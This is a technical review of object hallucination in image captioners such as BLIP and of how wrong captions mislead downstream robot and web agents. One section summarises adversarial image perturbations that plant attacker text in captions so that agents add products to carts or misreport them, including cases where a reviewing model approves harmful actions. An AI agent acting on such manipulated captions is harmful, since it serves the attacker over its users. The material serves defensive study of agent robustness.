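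The replacements also don't look like mostly near-synonyms. Lymperaiou and colleagues scored each pair's similarity with the Wu–Palmer measure, which depends on how far down WordNet the two words still share a category. Two words ten levels down score 0.9 if their nearest shared category is at level nine, and 0.6 if it is at level six. The average for BLIP-base was 0.57, so many of the pairs had only a broad category in common. Some of these would be real hallucinations, and others would be real objects that the annotators missed and the method paired with something else.

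GiT-large had the lowest error rate, but its captions also mentioned the fewest objects. The version tuned on COCO mentioned almost twice as many, and its error rate was no lower than BLIP-2's.

Claude's high rates are weak evidence for Lymperaiou and colleagues' conclusion that larger models don't necessarily hallucinate less, though the conclusion may be true. In short captions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had about as many objects without a counterpart as BLIP-large (7.1% and 6.1%). Most of the difference between the two models came from replacements and words that were too specific. Lymperaiou and colleagues point out that Claude was not trained specifically to write COCO-style captions, so it may often use a different word from the annotators for the same thing.

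The error rates for relations are higher still, at 74% for BLIP-base and 83% for BLIP-2. In one real mistake, BLIP put a dog on a man's lap when the dog was next to him and a laptop was on his lap. However, a relation only matches if both of its objects do. If 34% of objects fail to match, and the failures are independent, about 57% of relations fail because of their objects alone. The annotators also didn't record every true relation in a scene. For both reasons, these percentages aren't the share of relations that a person would call wrong.

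### The prompt that probably counted as an object

Prompting raised BLIP-base's measured error rate from 34% to 58%. Lymperaiou and colleagues attribute the increase to the model relying too much on language patterns, but a simpler explanation is that their software counted part of the prompt as a hallucinated object.

The paper calls the two settings "conditional" and "unconditional" captioning. It attributes them to different fine-tuning, but also says the experiments involved no further training, and it never gives a prompt. The models came from Hugging Face, where the model card for Li and colleagues' base captioner uses "conditional" for captions that begin with "a photography of". Lymperaiou and colleagues probably ran the code on that card or something close to it.

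If they did, every prompted caption contained the word "photography", which the parser could take for an object in the scene. The numbers fit this well. Prompting raised the average number of wrong objects per caption from 0.91 to 1.87 for BLIP-base and from 1.45 to 2.24 for BLIP-large, or by nearly one each time. Removing one object and one error from each prompted BLIP-base caption gives

$$\frac{1.87-1}{3.23-1}\approx 39\%$$

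and the same correction also gives 39% for BLIP-large. Without prompting, dividing the averages in the same way gives 36% and 40%. So the prompt may have had almost no effect on what the captioners got wrong.

Ben-Kish and colleagues' software for measuring hallucination also counted the "picture" in "A picture of..." as a hallucinated object, so they made it ignore "picture", "photo", "painting" and a few similar words.

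Prompting also seemed to bring the captions much closer to human ones. ROUGE-1, which measures shared words, rose from 0.16 to 0.35 for BLIP-base and from 0.13 to 0.40 for BLIP-large. Three opening words seem unlikely to raise the scores this much while making the content less accurate.

The low scores without a prompt are suspicious, though. GiT-base got a similar ROUGE-1 score (0.15) even after tuning on COCO's captions. Its score on BLEU, another measure of word overlap, was 0.0005, whereas Ben-Kish and colleagues measured 0.387 for the same model. The teams calculated BLEU somewhat differently, but that is unlikely to explain a several-hundredfold difference. Something probably went wrong in scoring these captions, so the overlap figures can't show whether prompting helps.

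### Objects that are not on the list

CHAIR has the opposite weakness to HalCECE, because it ignores every object outside COCO's 80 categories. Ben-Kish and colleagues show a BLIP-2 caption that mentions scissors, a pencil, a spool, thread and a mat, of which CHAIR checks only the scissors. CHAIR also misses errors because its synonym list groups different things together. If a captioner calls a goose a duck, CHAIR treats both as "bird" and counts no error. For a picture of a child playing the drums, it would also accept "a man playing the guitar", because "man" and "child" both count as "person" and guitars are not on the list.

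The OpenCHAIR benchmark covers about 2,400 kinds of object, more than CHAIR does. A language model wrote about 5,000 varied captions for it, and an image generator made a picture from each. The captioner under test describes each picture, and a language model checks whether the objects it mentions fit the original caption. By this measure, 17.0% of the objects in BLIP-2's captions were hallucinated, compared with 1.7% by CHAIR.

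Many of those were false alarms. The caption used to make a picture doesn't list everything in it, so the language model can reject a captioner's correct description. Ben-Kish and colleagues checked samples from several captioners by hand. The table combines their results for BLIP-large and BLIP-2.

| | CHAIR, COCO photographs | OpenCHAIR, generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Objects checked | 856 | 856 |
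| Flagged as hallucinated | 19 | 171 |
| Flagged correctly | 14 | 85 |
| Hallucinated but not flagged | 8 | 0 |
| Hallucinated, according to people | 2.6% | 9.9% |

OpenCHAIR caught every hallucination, but half of its flags were wrong. CHAIR wrongly flagged few objects but missed 8 of the 22 real errors. The last row is the best available estimate of how often these two captioners name absent objects, because people checked each object. It suggests that about one in 40 mentions of common objects in ordinary photographs is wrong, and about one in 10 mentions of unusual objects in generated pictures. The first figure is based on only 22 errors, so it could easily be off by a third or more.

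*ALOHa* (2024) introduced another measure that doesn't need a fixed list of objects. It uses a language model to extract the objects from a caption, then compares them with human captions and object detections. On COCO captions that people had labelled for hallucinations, the measure correctly identified 13.6% more hallucinated objects than CHAIR. On NoCaps, which has less familiar objects, it identified 30.8% more.

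A fixed list of objects can also make an improvement look broader than it is. Ben-Kish and colleagues tested TLC-A, a method that chooses among candidate captions using the model's confidence in words for COCO's 80 objects. According to CHAIR, it lowered the share of BLIP-2 captions with an absent object from 2.6% to 2.0%, but OpenCHAIR's rate stayed at 17.0%.

The next table shows the share of objects that each measure counts as wrong. All rates are for captions generated without a prompt.

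| Measure | Source | BLIP-base | BLIP-large | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR | Ben-Kish and colleagues | 2.6% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| CHAIR | Dai and colleagues | 4.9% | 4.7% | not tested |
| HalCECE, no counterpart | Lymperaiou and colleagues | 3.8% | 6.1% | 3.6–4.3% |
| OpenCHAIR | Ben-Kish and colleagues | 17.6% | 19.2% | 17.0% |
| HalCECE, all errors | Lymperaiou and colleagues | 34.3% | 39.2% | 33.1–33.3% |

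None of these figures includes wrong colours or numbers, and incoherent captions can get a perfect score. For example, "arafed woman" passes CHAIR if there is a person in the picture. The tests also used whole images, so the error rate for region crops from a robot's camera is unknown and may well be higher.

### Longer captions

A caption with more objects has more chances to be wrong. If each object has a probability $q$ of being absent, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one error among $n$ objects is

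$$1-(1-q)^n$$

Dai and colleagues found that 4.7% of the objects BLIP-large mentions are hallucinated. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one hallucinated object is about 9% for a caption with two objects and 38% for one with ten. A model that writes a paragraph can therefore have a much higher error rate per caption than BLIP while being just as accurate about each object. *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024) notes that asking for a description "in brief" or "in detail" can also affect a model's CHAIR score.

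The rate per object often rises as well. Ben-Kish and colleagues ran BLIP-large's captions through LURE, which is meant to remove hallucinations by having a larger VLM rewrite the text. LURE was designed for long descriptions, and it turned short captions into long ones. One caption about a woman in a kitchen became a paragraph that included sushi, pasta, cucumbers and apples. The share of captions that named an absent object rose from 3.5% to 35.4%, and the share of named objects that were absent rose from 2.3% to 12.1%. If length only gave the model more chances to make a mistake, the second figure would have stayed the same.

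### Mentions that claim nothing

A caption can name an object without claiming that it is there, as in "no dog in sight". A measure that only looks for object words would count the missing dog as a hallucination. Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, studied these mentions in detailed descriptions of COCO images by five VLMs. They call them non-assertive and divide them into four kinds:

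- negation, such as "no cars are visible"
- hedging, such as "possibly a remote control"
- purpose, such as "a bench for people to sit on"
- depiction, such as "a painting of a ship"

GPT-4o read each caption without the image and judged whether it claimed the object was present. COCO's object labels then determined whether the object was there. Two people relabelled 250 of the mentions, and on average they agreed with GPT-4o about 91% of the time.

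Non-assertive mentions are rare, at 1.3% of object mentions for LLaVA-1.5 and 4.2% to 5.0% for the four newer models. They still distort the newer models' CHAIR scores because those models also rarely hallucinate. In 1,000 object mentions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about 50 are non-assertive, and CHAIR wrongly counts about 25 of these (49%) as hallucinations. Of the other 950, about 63 are hallucinations by COCO's labels, and CHAIR counts about 43 of these (68%). So about 25 of the 68 mentions that CHAIR counts as hallucinations, or 37%, are not claims. Across the four newer models, this share was 28% to 37%, compared with about 2% for LLaVA-1.5.

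Using a language model to read the captions only partly solves this. THRONE, a measure that uses one to check whether a caption implies that an object exists, handled most negations correctly. But it still counted about half of all non-assertive mentions as hallucinations, including most depictions.

Error detectors have the same problem. Hsu and colleagues tested twelve of them, setting each threshold so that the detector would flag 10% of the objects that captions correctly claimed. Detectors trained on examples flagged 56% of non-assertive mentions on average, and those that needed no training flagged 31%. For LLaVA-1.5, adding about 100 non-assertive examples to the training data reduced the trained detectors' rate to between 4% and 6%. The newer models needed five to ten times as many examples for a similar improvement, and the detectors then missed more real hallucinations.

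This probably matters less for BLIP, whose short captions have little room for hedges or remarks about what is missing. It probably still matters for depictions, since even a short caption can mention a poster of a horse.

### Where newer models stand

The same study has some of the most recent hallucination rates for captions. For each model, Hsu and colleagues took 2,000 random COCO images and measured the share of claimed objects that were absent:

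| Model | Claimed objects that were absent |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 5.7% |

These rates are somewhat too high because they rely on COCO's object labels alone. Under CHAIR, which also accepts objects that people mentioned in their captions, only 64% to 74% of the newer models' apparent hallucinations still count, which lowers the rates to roughly 3.6% to 6.6%. That is close to what Dai and colleagues found for BLIP, but the newer models wrote descriptions of up to 128 tokens rather than one short sentence. They seem to give far more detail with a similar error rate per object. Even so, the share of incorrect sentences in HalDec-Bench, a test for caption checkers, ranged from 6.5% to 26.6%.

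*HalluWord* (Shi, Fu et al., 2026) reports a much higher figure for six small open VLMs, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3.5-4B. About 56% of their answers about ordinary images and 58% of those about AI-generated images contained at least one hallucinated word. The answers averaged about ten words, much like a BLIP caption. But they responded to specific questions, many from datasets designed to expose hallucinations, so the figures are not a base rate for captions.

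The models in both studies are much weaker than the best ones available. The closest evidence for the best models also comes from tests of question answering. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) gave 18 current models 544 questions that people find easy, 316 of which included an image. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try.

They were less consistent across repeated tries. The questions came in groups of four similar ones, and a model passed a group only if it answered every question correctly on all four tries. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 90.2% of the groups that tested vision. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 69.9%, and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 62.4%. More reasoning helped little with these questions. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort raised its vision score by 3.1 percentage points, compared with 42.4 on mathematics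 and similar tasks.

Across all 18 models, mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting accounted for 23%. Claude Fable 5.2 assigned these causes, and a second model that repeated the work attributed 72% to visual perception. In about 16% of the wrong answers, an object in the image was partly hidden or overlapping.

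Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had got wrong, so it overstates how often the models fail in ordinary use. It is more useful for showing which mistakes remain. Current models rarely miss what a picture plainly shows, but they still get the number and position of objects wrong. CHAIR counts neither error, so a caption that puts three mugs to the left of a sink can get a perfect score when the picture shows four mugs to the right of it.

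## What happens when an agent acts on a wrong caption?

Most of the error rates above are for whole photographs, but agents often act on captions of cropped parts of an image. A robot may store a caption for each object in a room, and a program that operates a computer may store one for each icon on the screen. Crops are harder to caption, and the model that plans the next action often has no way to detect a mistake.

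### Why crops are harder

A tight crop gives the captioner more detail but less context. When BLIP captions a whole photograph of 640 by 480 pixels, an object 89 pixels across covers about 15 of the 576 patches. In a tight crop, the object covers nearly all of them, but the captioner can no longer use the rest of the room to tell whether a white box is a fridge or a bedside cabinet.

Lian, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off in *Describe Anything*. They built a captioner for image regions and a test, DLC-Bench, in which a language model answers 892 questions about the captioner's descriptions. A description gains a point for a correct detail, loses some credit for a wrong one, and gets nothing for omitting a detail. The description can also gain points by avoiding likely mistakes, such as describing something outside the region, but only if it identifies the object correctly.

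The researchers compared versions of their captioner that received different parts of the image. Their design also supplies a mask that marks the object's pixels.

| Input | Correct details | Mistakes avoided | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 32.1% | 65.4% | 48.7% |
| Tight crop | 43.5% | 76.6% | 60.1% |
| Crop with surroundings | 47.3% | 83.6% | 65.4% |
| Whole image and crop with surroundings | 52.3% | 82.2% | 67.3% |

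The tight crop did much better than the whole image, so losing detail mattered more here than losing context. Context still helped, since adding some surroundings to the crop raised the average by another five points. A description also scores badly if it leaves details out, so these scores are not error rates.

A wider crop would lose little detail, because a box three times as wide as the 89-pixel object is 267 pixels across, and BLIP would still have to enlarge it. But BLIP doesn't receive a mask, so a wider box makes it more likely to describe a neighbouring object instead.

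Even a tight box can include other objects. If a potted plant stands in front of a television, "a potted plant in a living room" may be a true caption of the crop, but it becomes an error when the software stores it as a description of the television. CHAIR would not count the plant as a hallucination, because it is in the image.

The best input also depends on how the captioner was trained. Lian and colleagues tested several older region captioners, though not BLIP, on both whole images and crops. Switching from whole images to crops raised VP-SPHINX's score from 22.5% to 49.0% but lowered ControlCap's from 47.0% to 28.6%.

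Partly hidden objects and odd viewpoints probably cause more errors, but DLC-Bench has no separate scores for them. People usually frame a photograph so that its subject is recognisable, whereas a robot photographs a chair from wherever the robot is, perhaps from behind and with a table in the way.

### From a crop to an action

*ConceptGraphs* (Gu, Kuwajerwala and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot system whose planner depends on captions. The system finds objects in the camera images and locates each one in 3D. LLaVA then captions up to ten crops of each object, selected with a preference for views that show more of it. GPT-4 merges these captions into one, partly because LLaVA's individual captions were "incoherent or unreliable". The system stores the merged caption in its map, along with the object's size and position.

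In one experiment, objects blocked every route to a wheeled robot's goal. GPT-4 used the captions to decide which objects the robot could safely push or drive through. The robot went through a curtain and pushed a basketball aside, but avoided some bricks, a flower pot and an iron dumbbell.

Suppose the system had captioned the dumbbell as "a black foam roller". The error would pass through the pipeline like this:

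1. **Crop:** The software finds the right object and records its position correctly.
2. **Caption:** The map stores "a black foam roller".
3. **Plan:** GPT-4 reads the caption and concludes that the robot can push the object.
4. **Action:** The software doesn't mark the object as an obstacle, so the robot may drive into it.

Everything after the caption works as intended. GPT-4's conclusion is reasonable for a foam roller, and the stored size wouldn't reveal the mistake if the two objects were about the same size.

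Human raters judged only 71% of this system's final captions correct, and Gu and colleagues attribute most of the errors to LLaVA. Most error rates for BLIP's whole-image captions are much lower, but the captioner, the images and the way of judging errors were all different.

The planner can also add its own guesses. When a user asked for a paperweight, GPT-4 suggested a ceramic vase partly because of its "assumed weight", although the map didn't record the vase's weight.

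Another experiment suggests how much information a caption can lose. Gu and colleagues searched maps of simulated rooms for objects that matched people's descriptions. GPT-4, which read the captions, found the right object 61% of the time with one guess and 64% with three. CLIP, which compared the descriptions with stored image features, went from 59% to 86%. Extra guesses probably helped GPT-4 so little because the map listed some of the right objects under the wrong names.

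Captions worked better for requests that needed reasoning, such as "something to drink other than soda". GPT-4's first choice was right for 80% of these, compared with 26% for CLIP, though there were only a few such requests.

### A wrong caption for an icon

*OmniParser for Pure Vision Based GUI Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a caption that made an agent fail. OmniParser helps a model operate a computer from screenshots. It puts a numbered box around each icon and piece of text, reads the text, and captions the icons with a version of BLIP-2. GPT-4V then receives the numbered screenshot and the list of descriptions and chooses a box to click.

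The task was to find the "More information" button, an icon of three dots. OmniParser found the icon, but BLIP-2 captioned it as "a loading or buffering indicator". Three dots can mean that something is loading, and BLIP-2 had only the crop. The agent failed even though GPT-4V had the whole screenshot.

In another failure, GPT-4V chose the wrong switch on a screen with seven alarms. The task involved the alarm set for 7:30, but all the switches were identical, so even an accurate caption of a cropped switch would not distinguish it from the others.

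Lu and colleagues had already trained BLIP-2 on 7,185 icon descriptions, mostly because its original captions described what icons looked like rather than what they did. For example, it captioned the settings icon "a grey and white image of a gear wheel". That was accurate, but after training it produced "Settings", which is much more useful to an agent.

Despite the errors, adding the descriptions raised GPT-4V's accuracy at choosing the right box from 70.5% to 93.8% in 112 tests. The improvement was larger on screens with more than 40 boxes, where accuracy rose from 62% to 90%. However, the descriptions included text read from the screen as well as icon captions, so the captions account for only part of the improvement.

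### Captions that leave out what matters

*VisualWebArena* (2024) tests agents on 910 tasks on a shopping site, a forum and a classified ads site. GPT-4 completed 7.25% of the tasks with only the text of each page, and 12.75% when it also had BLIP-2 captions of the images. GPT-4V, which had a screenshot as well as the captions, completed 15.05%. People completed 88.7% of a sample of the tasks. These results are old, but GPT-4o, the best of several models added later, still reached only 19.78%.

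This comparison shows that captions help, but not how much their quality matters. The researchers also compared two captioners, using the weaker GPT-3.5 as the agent. GPT-3.5 completed 27 tasks with BLIP-2's captions and 25 with LLaVA's, which is too small a difference to mean much.

Some failures came from captions that were true but too vague. In one task, the agent received a photograph of Pittsburgh and had to find the forum for that city. BLIP-2's caption was "city skyline with many tall buildings", which could describe hundreds of cities. GPT-4V identified Pittsburgh from company logos on the buildings.

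A missing detail can cause an agent to undo a correct action. In another task, GPT-4 had to add a poster with waves to a wish list. It chose the right poster, whose caption mentioned a lighthouse, but removed it after checking the wish list and finding no mention of waves.

Captions were especially limiting when the task required reading text in an image. Agents with captions completed 6.4% of those tasks, compared with 12.2% for agents that also had the screenshot.

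### Finding the way from captions

*NavGPT* (Zhou, Hong and Wu, 2023) tested an agent that follows instructions such as "go up the stairs" through simulated buildings. At each position, BLIP-2 captions 24 views in different directions. GPT-3.5 shortens these captions, an object detector adds nearby objects and their distances, and GPT-4 decides where to go next without receiving any images.

The GPT-4 agent stopped within three metres of its goal 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the best specialised model in the comparison. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the gap to information lost in the captions and in the summaries of earlier steps. But the specialised model had also been trained on this navigation task, unlike GPT-4.

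In smaller tests with GPT-3.5, adding detected objects to BLIP-2's captions raised the success rate from about 11% to 16%, which suggests that the captions often left out useful landmarks.

The agent's success also varied with the width of each view. In 216 trials per setting, it succeeded 30 times with views 30 degrees wide, 36 times with 45 degrees, and 22 times with 60 degrees. Zhou and colleagues say that wide views led to general descriptions of the room, while narrow ones showed too little to identify objects. This resembles the trade-off in cropping. However, the number of views also changed between settings, and the difference between 30 and 45 degrees could be due to chance.

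### When the scene description conflicts with the task

A planner might detect an error if a wrong caption makes its task impossible. For example, if the captioner labels the only washing machine in a house as a cabinet, a robot told to wash clothes should report that it can't find a washing machine.

Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *HEAL*, tested how language models handle this kind of conflict. They took household tasks from two simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, and gave 12 models a written task and a list of the objects in the scene. The models had to produce goals for a robot, such as putting the soap inside the washing machine. The researchers then created 2,574 altered prompts by changing either the task or the list in one of four ways:

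- mentioning an object in the task that was not in the scene
- removing an object that the task needed from the list
- replacing the names of objects in the list with synonyms
- replacing the whole list with objects from an unrelated scene

They used CHAIR to measure the share of objects in the robot's goals that were not in the list. The table gives the VirtualHome results for four of the models.

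| Change | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 3.7% |
| Absent object in the task | 2.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 25.6% |
| Needed object removed | 7.6% | 16.6% | 2.2% | 20.4% |
| Objects renamed | 22.6% | 31.0% | 3.0% | 17.0% |
| Unrelated scene | 36.8% | 14.4% | 6.0% | 38.5% |

Most models did worst with the unrelated scene, where the right response was to make no plan. In BEHAVIOR, where the tasks are simpler and more explicit, GPT-4o's rate still rose from 0% to 31.9%. These models are now old, and newer ones may be better at refusing impossible tasks.

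The results for synonyms need a different interpretation. If the list contains "pail" and the model writes "bucket", its output probably describes the scene correctly, but the plan can still fail because the robot's software may have no object called "bucket". Captioners create the same problem when they use different words for one object.

Plans that avoided invented objects could still make no sense. When told to turn on a washing machine in a scene without one, a model turned on the shower. Another model, told to pick up a cat that wasn't there, noted that there was no cat and then picked up some clothes. Both plans used only objects in the scene, so CHAIR would count no errors.

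Telling the models which objects they had invented helped, but not always by much. With the unrelated scene, Llama-3-8B's rate fell from 38.5% to 17.2%, while Gemma-2-9B's fell only from 52.6% to 38.2%.

Chakraborty and colleagues edited the lists themselves, without using a captioner, and did not carry out the plans. Their tests resemble captions that miss or rename an object, but don't cover captions that invent one. If a caption adds a nonexistent washing machine to the list, a plan that uses the machine agrees with the scene description, so there is no conflict for the planner to detect.

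Giving the planner an image as well as the list could reveal such errors. In a small test with three VLMs, the researchers added an absent object to the task and measured how often it appeared in the output. For Gemma-3-12B, the object appeared 36.7% of the time with only an image, 33.0% with only the list, and 24.1% with both. The other two models showed the same pattern. But the list was accurate, so the test doesn't show how well an image corrects a false caption.

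### Captions altered on purpose

An attacker can also change an image so that a captioner describes it falsely. The changes can be too small for people to notice and still make the caption contain whatever the attacker wants. Captioners with public weights are easier targets because attackers can examine how they work.

*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 200 tasks based on *VisualWebArena*. The attacker was an ordinary user of the site, such as a seller who could change only the picture of their own product. They might try to make the agent report the wrong colour or add the product to its cart.

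The attacker's text appeared in 92% of the captions, and an agent using GPT-4o achieved the attacker's goal in 31% of the runs. About two-thirds of the false captions did not lead to the attacker's goal because GPT-4o also had a screenshot of the page. An agent using the older GPT-4V achieved the attacker's goal in 67% of the runs.

Instructing GPT-4o to trust the image over the text did not help. The attack almost never succeeded when GPT-4o captioned each image separately and replaced any captions that disagreed with its own. However, this defense requires many more calls to the model, and an attacker could target the new captions too. In a different attack that didn't require access to the model's weights, 38% of the captions that GPT-4o wrote for itself contained the attacker's text.

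A second model that reviewed the agent's actions lowered the attack's success rate, from 31% to 25%, only when it had an accurate caption. When the reviewer received the same false caption as the agent, the rate rose to 36%, because the reviewer rejected some correct actions and approved some harmful ones.

Removing captions makes these attacks harder but does not stop them. An agent that used only the screenshot achieved the attacker's goal in 10% of runs. This was under the attack that doesn't need the model's weights, so the figure isn't directly comparable with 31%.

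VLMs with public weights can be as vulnerable as older captioners. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), attacks designed to produce a particular caption succeeded almost every time against a standard version of LLaVA. The researchers also trained versions that resisted these attacks and still captioned normal images well.

### Which agents still need captions

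Web agents have the least reason to keep using BLIP-2, because current VLMs can read screenshots directly. Icon captions were partly a workaround for GPT-4V, which could not give a button's exact coordinates and often confused numbered boxes. An agent does not need these captions if its model can locate the right button itself.

Navigation agents have also moved from captions to image features. *NavGPT-2* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2024) replaced NavGPT's captions with 32 vectors for each view, using a descendant of BLIP-2's Q-Former. The main version succeeded 68% to 74% of the time in unfamiliar buildings, depending on its size and training data, compared with 34% for NavGPT.

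Most of this improvement probably came from training the agent to navigate. Zhou and colleagues tested a similar navigation network without the language model, and it reached 68%. When they removed most of the navigation network from the smaller NavGPT-2, success fell from 68% to 21%, so image features alone were not enough.

Captions are still useful when an agent needs a record of objects it can no longer see. A robot can't give its planner every view of a building, but it can search a list of short descriptions. RAG-3DSG and the memory-augmented agents of Galliena, Rosa and colleagues, both from 2026, still caption individual objects. In these systems, a wrong caption can affect decisions long after the robot has left the room.

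## Can another model tell whether a caption fits the image?

The best time to catch a wrong caption is before the robot stores it, while the software still has the crop and a second model can compare the two. The software can compute a match score, or it can use more compute and ask a judge model, a general VLM, whether the caption is true. Match scores are good at catching captions that belong to a different picture, but they miss most smaller errors. The best judge models do much better, though they are still less reliable on mistakes by strong captioners.

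### CLIPScore

CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs from the web with a contrastive objective like BLIP's, so its vectors for an image and a text tend to point in similar directions when the two belong together. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned this into a score for captions. For a caption vector $\mathbf{c}$ and an image vector $\mathbf{v}$,

$$\text{CLIPScore}(\mathbf{c},\mathbf{v}) = 2.5\cdot\max\big(\cos(\mathbf{c},\mathbf{v}),\,0\big), \qquad \cos(\mathbf{c},\mathbf{v})=\frac{\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{c}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

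The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In practice it ran from about 0 to 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 spreads the scores over most of the range from 0 to 1. A cosine of 0.30 becomes a score of 0.75. The multiplication doesn't change the captions' ranking, so it has no effect on AUROC. With this method, a single consumer graphics card scored about 4,000 captions a minute.

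Hessel and colleagues tested CLIPScore on pairs of captions for the same image. When people had written both captions and one was wrong, the right one scored higher 99.3% of the time. In a harder test, FOIL, the wrong caption was a copy of the right one with a single noun phrase changed, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle". The right caption scored higher in 87.2% of these pairs, where guessing would get 50%. When a captioning model had written both captions, the one most people preferred scored higher 70.4% of the time.

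These tests are easier than the real task. Software that has just captioned a crop has only that caption, with no correct one to compare it with. It has to decide whether a score of 0.70 is low, even though scores also vary with the picture and the phrasing.

FOIL's errors are also artificial. Ahmadi and Agrawal (2023), in *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics*, used mistakes that a model had made. They collected answers to questions about photographs from a model called ALBEF, then had a language model turn each question and answer into a caption-like sentence. Such mistakes are often plausible. For example, given a picture of someone in yellow trousers near a red car, the model might describe the trousers as red.

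Across 179,297 of these sentences, the average rescaled score was 0.480 for the right ones and 0.481 for the wrong ones. Ahmadi and Agrawal also paired 38,383 wrong sentences with versions that gave the right answer, leaving out yes-or-no questions. CLIPScore failed to score the right version higher in 46.3% of pairs, only slightly better than chance. People failed to choose the right version in 15.4% of a sample of 2,000. Some of the sentences were faulty, since crowd workers rejected 255 of the 2,000 they checked. That may explain many of the human failures, but not the gap between people and CLIPScore.

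The kind of error made a large difference:

| Question behind the sentence | Average score, right answer | Average score, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| What animal? | 0.544 | 0.436 |
| What sport? | 0.584 | 0.480 |
| What color? | 0.466 | 0.454 |
| How many? | 0.468 | 0.475 |
| What time? | 0.405 | 0.469 |

CLIPScore was often lower when a caption named the wrong object, but a wrong colour hardly changed the score, and wrong counts and clock times scored higher than right ones. It also handled negation poorly, so "no dog" may score well for a picture of a dog.

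A fixed cut-off does not solve this. People who clean web data often discard any text whose cosine similarity to its image is below 0.3. In *Noise-aware Learning from Web-crawled Image-Text Data for Image Captioning*, Kang, Mun and colleagues (2022) tried cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.35. They got the best captioner with 0.3, but that cut-off also removed informative descriptions, and 0.35 left almost nothing. The captions in *FINEMATCH* (2024), a dataset of mismatched captions, have average CLIP scores between 0.3 and 0.35. If those scores are plain cosines, as seems likely, a typical wrong caption would pass the 0.3 cut-off. *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?* (2024) also concludes that CLIPScore may be inadequate by itself when errors are subtle and infrequent.

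### How BLIP's matching head decides

CLIP reduces the whole image to one vector before the caption plays any part. BLIP's matching head can use more detail. The text network processes the caption with cross-attention to the image patches at every layer, so the vector for "red" can draw on the patches that show the couch. An extra token collects the result for the whole pair, and a linear layer turns its vector into two numbers, $z_{\text{match}}$ and $z_{\text{mismatch}}$. The match probability is

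$$p_{\text{match}}=\frac{e^{z_{\text{match}}}}{e^{z_{\text{match}}}+e^{z_{\text{mismatch}}}}$$

If the two numbers are 1.5 and −0.5, the probability is about 0.88. With two classes, the head predicts a mismatch whenever the probability falls below 0.5.

BLIP also has a contrastive score, a cosine similarity like CLIP's. *Improving Image Captioning Descriptiveness by Ranking and LLM-based Fusion* (2023) averages this cosine and the match probability and calls the result BLIPScore. Other papers use that name for the cosine alone, so two published BLIPScores may not be comparable.

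The matching head takes more compute than the cosine because it has to process each image and caption together. For image search, Li and colleagues therefore used the cosine to make a shortlist of up to 256 candidates and the matching head only to reorder it. A robot with one caption per crop doesn't need a shortlist, because it has only one pair to score for each crop.

*LLMScore* (2023) says the head is better suited to fine detail than cosine similarity, but also cites tests in which BLIP and CLIP were no better than chance at attributes, relations and word order. The training task may be part of the reason. Even the wrong captions chosen to resemble the right ones usually differed from them in several ways, so the head was trained on few captions with only one wrong word.

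### What BLIP's own filter rejected

Li and colleagues cleaned BLIP's web data with a method they call CapFilt (captioning and filtering). They fine-tuned two copies of the model on COCO, one as the captioner and one as the filter, and the filter discarded any text that its matching head classified as a mismatch with the image.

The share of captions that the filter rejected depended on how the captioner chose its words, and on whether the two copies were really separate:

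| Captioner and filter | Decoding method | Captions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned separately | Beam search | 19% |
| Fine-tuned separately | Nucleus sampling | 25% |
| Sharing parameters | Nucleus sampling | 8% |

The first two figures make sense, since sampling takes more risks than beam search.

The 8% is a warning sign that the filter missed bad captions. If sharing parameters had made the captions more accurate, a new model trained on them should have improved, but it did slightly worse, with a CIDEr score of 103.5 on NoCaps compared with 105.1. Li and colleagues mainly blame "confirmation bias", meaning that the filter was less likely to reject bad captions because it shared its parameters with the model that wrote them. Whatever led the captioner to label a bench a couch would also lead the filter to accept that label.

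A low rejection rate can therefore mean either that the captions are good or that the filter misses the same kinds of errors the captioner makes. The 19% and 25% figures are rejection rates, not error rates, because they include any good captions the filter rejected.

BLIP's captioning and matching models started from the same pretrained weights, so they probably still share some mistakes, although fine-tuning them separately helped. A checker from a different model family would be safer for BLIP's captions of image crops.

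The filter did improve the training data. With 14 million images, the NoCaps score was 102.2 with neither new captions nor filtering, 102.7 or 103.4 with just one of them, and 105.1 with both. In *Leveraging Image-Text Similarity and Caption Modification for the DataComp Challenge*, Yokoo, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tried twelve models for selecting web data to train a new CLIP model, and BLIP-2 fine-tuned on COCO gave the best result. Larger CLIP models, which are better at most other tasks, were worse filters than a small one.

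But filtering is easier when cleaning a dataset, because much of the bad web text has nothing to do with its image and there is plenty of data to replace what is discarded. Yokoo and colleagues kept only the top 35%. *Technical Report of NICE Challenge at CVPR 2024* (2024) describes a system that generated many captions for each image and kept the half with the highest BLIP-2 matching scores. A robot with only one caption for each object would lose half of its map if it filtered this way.

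### High scores for piles of nouns

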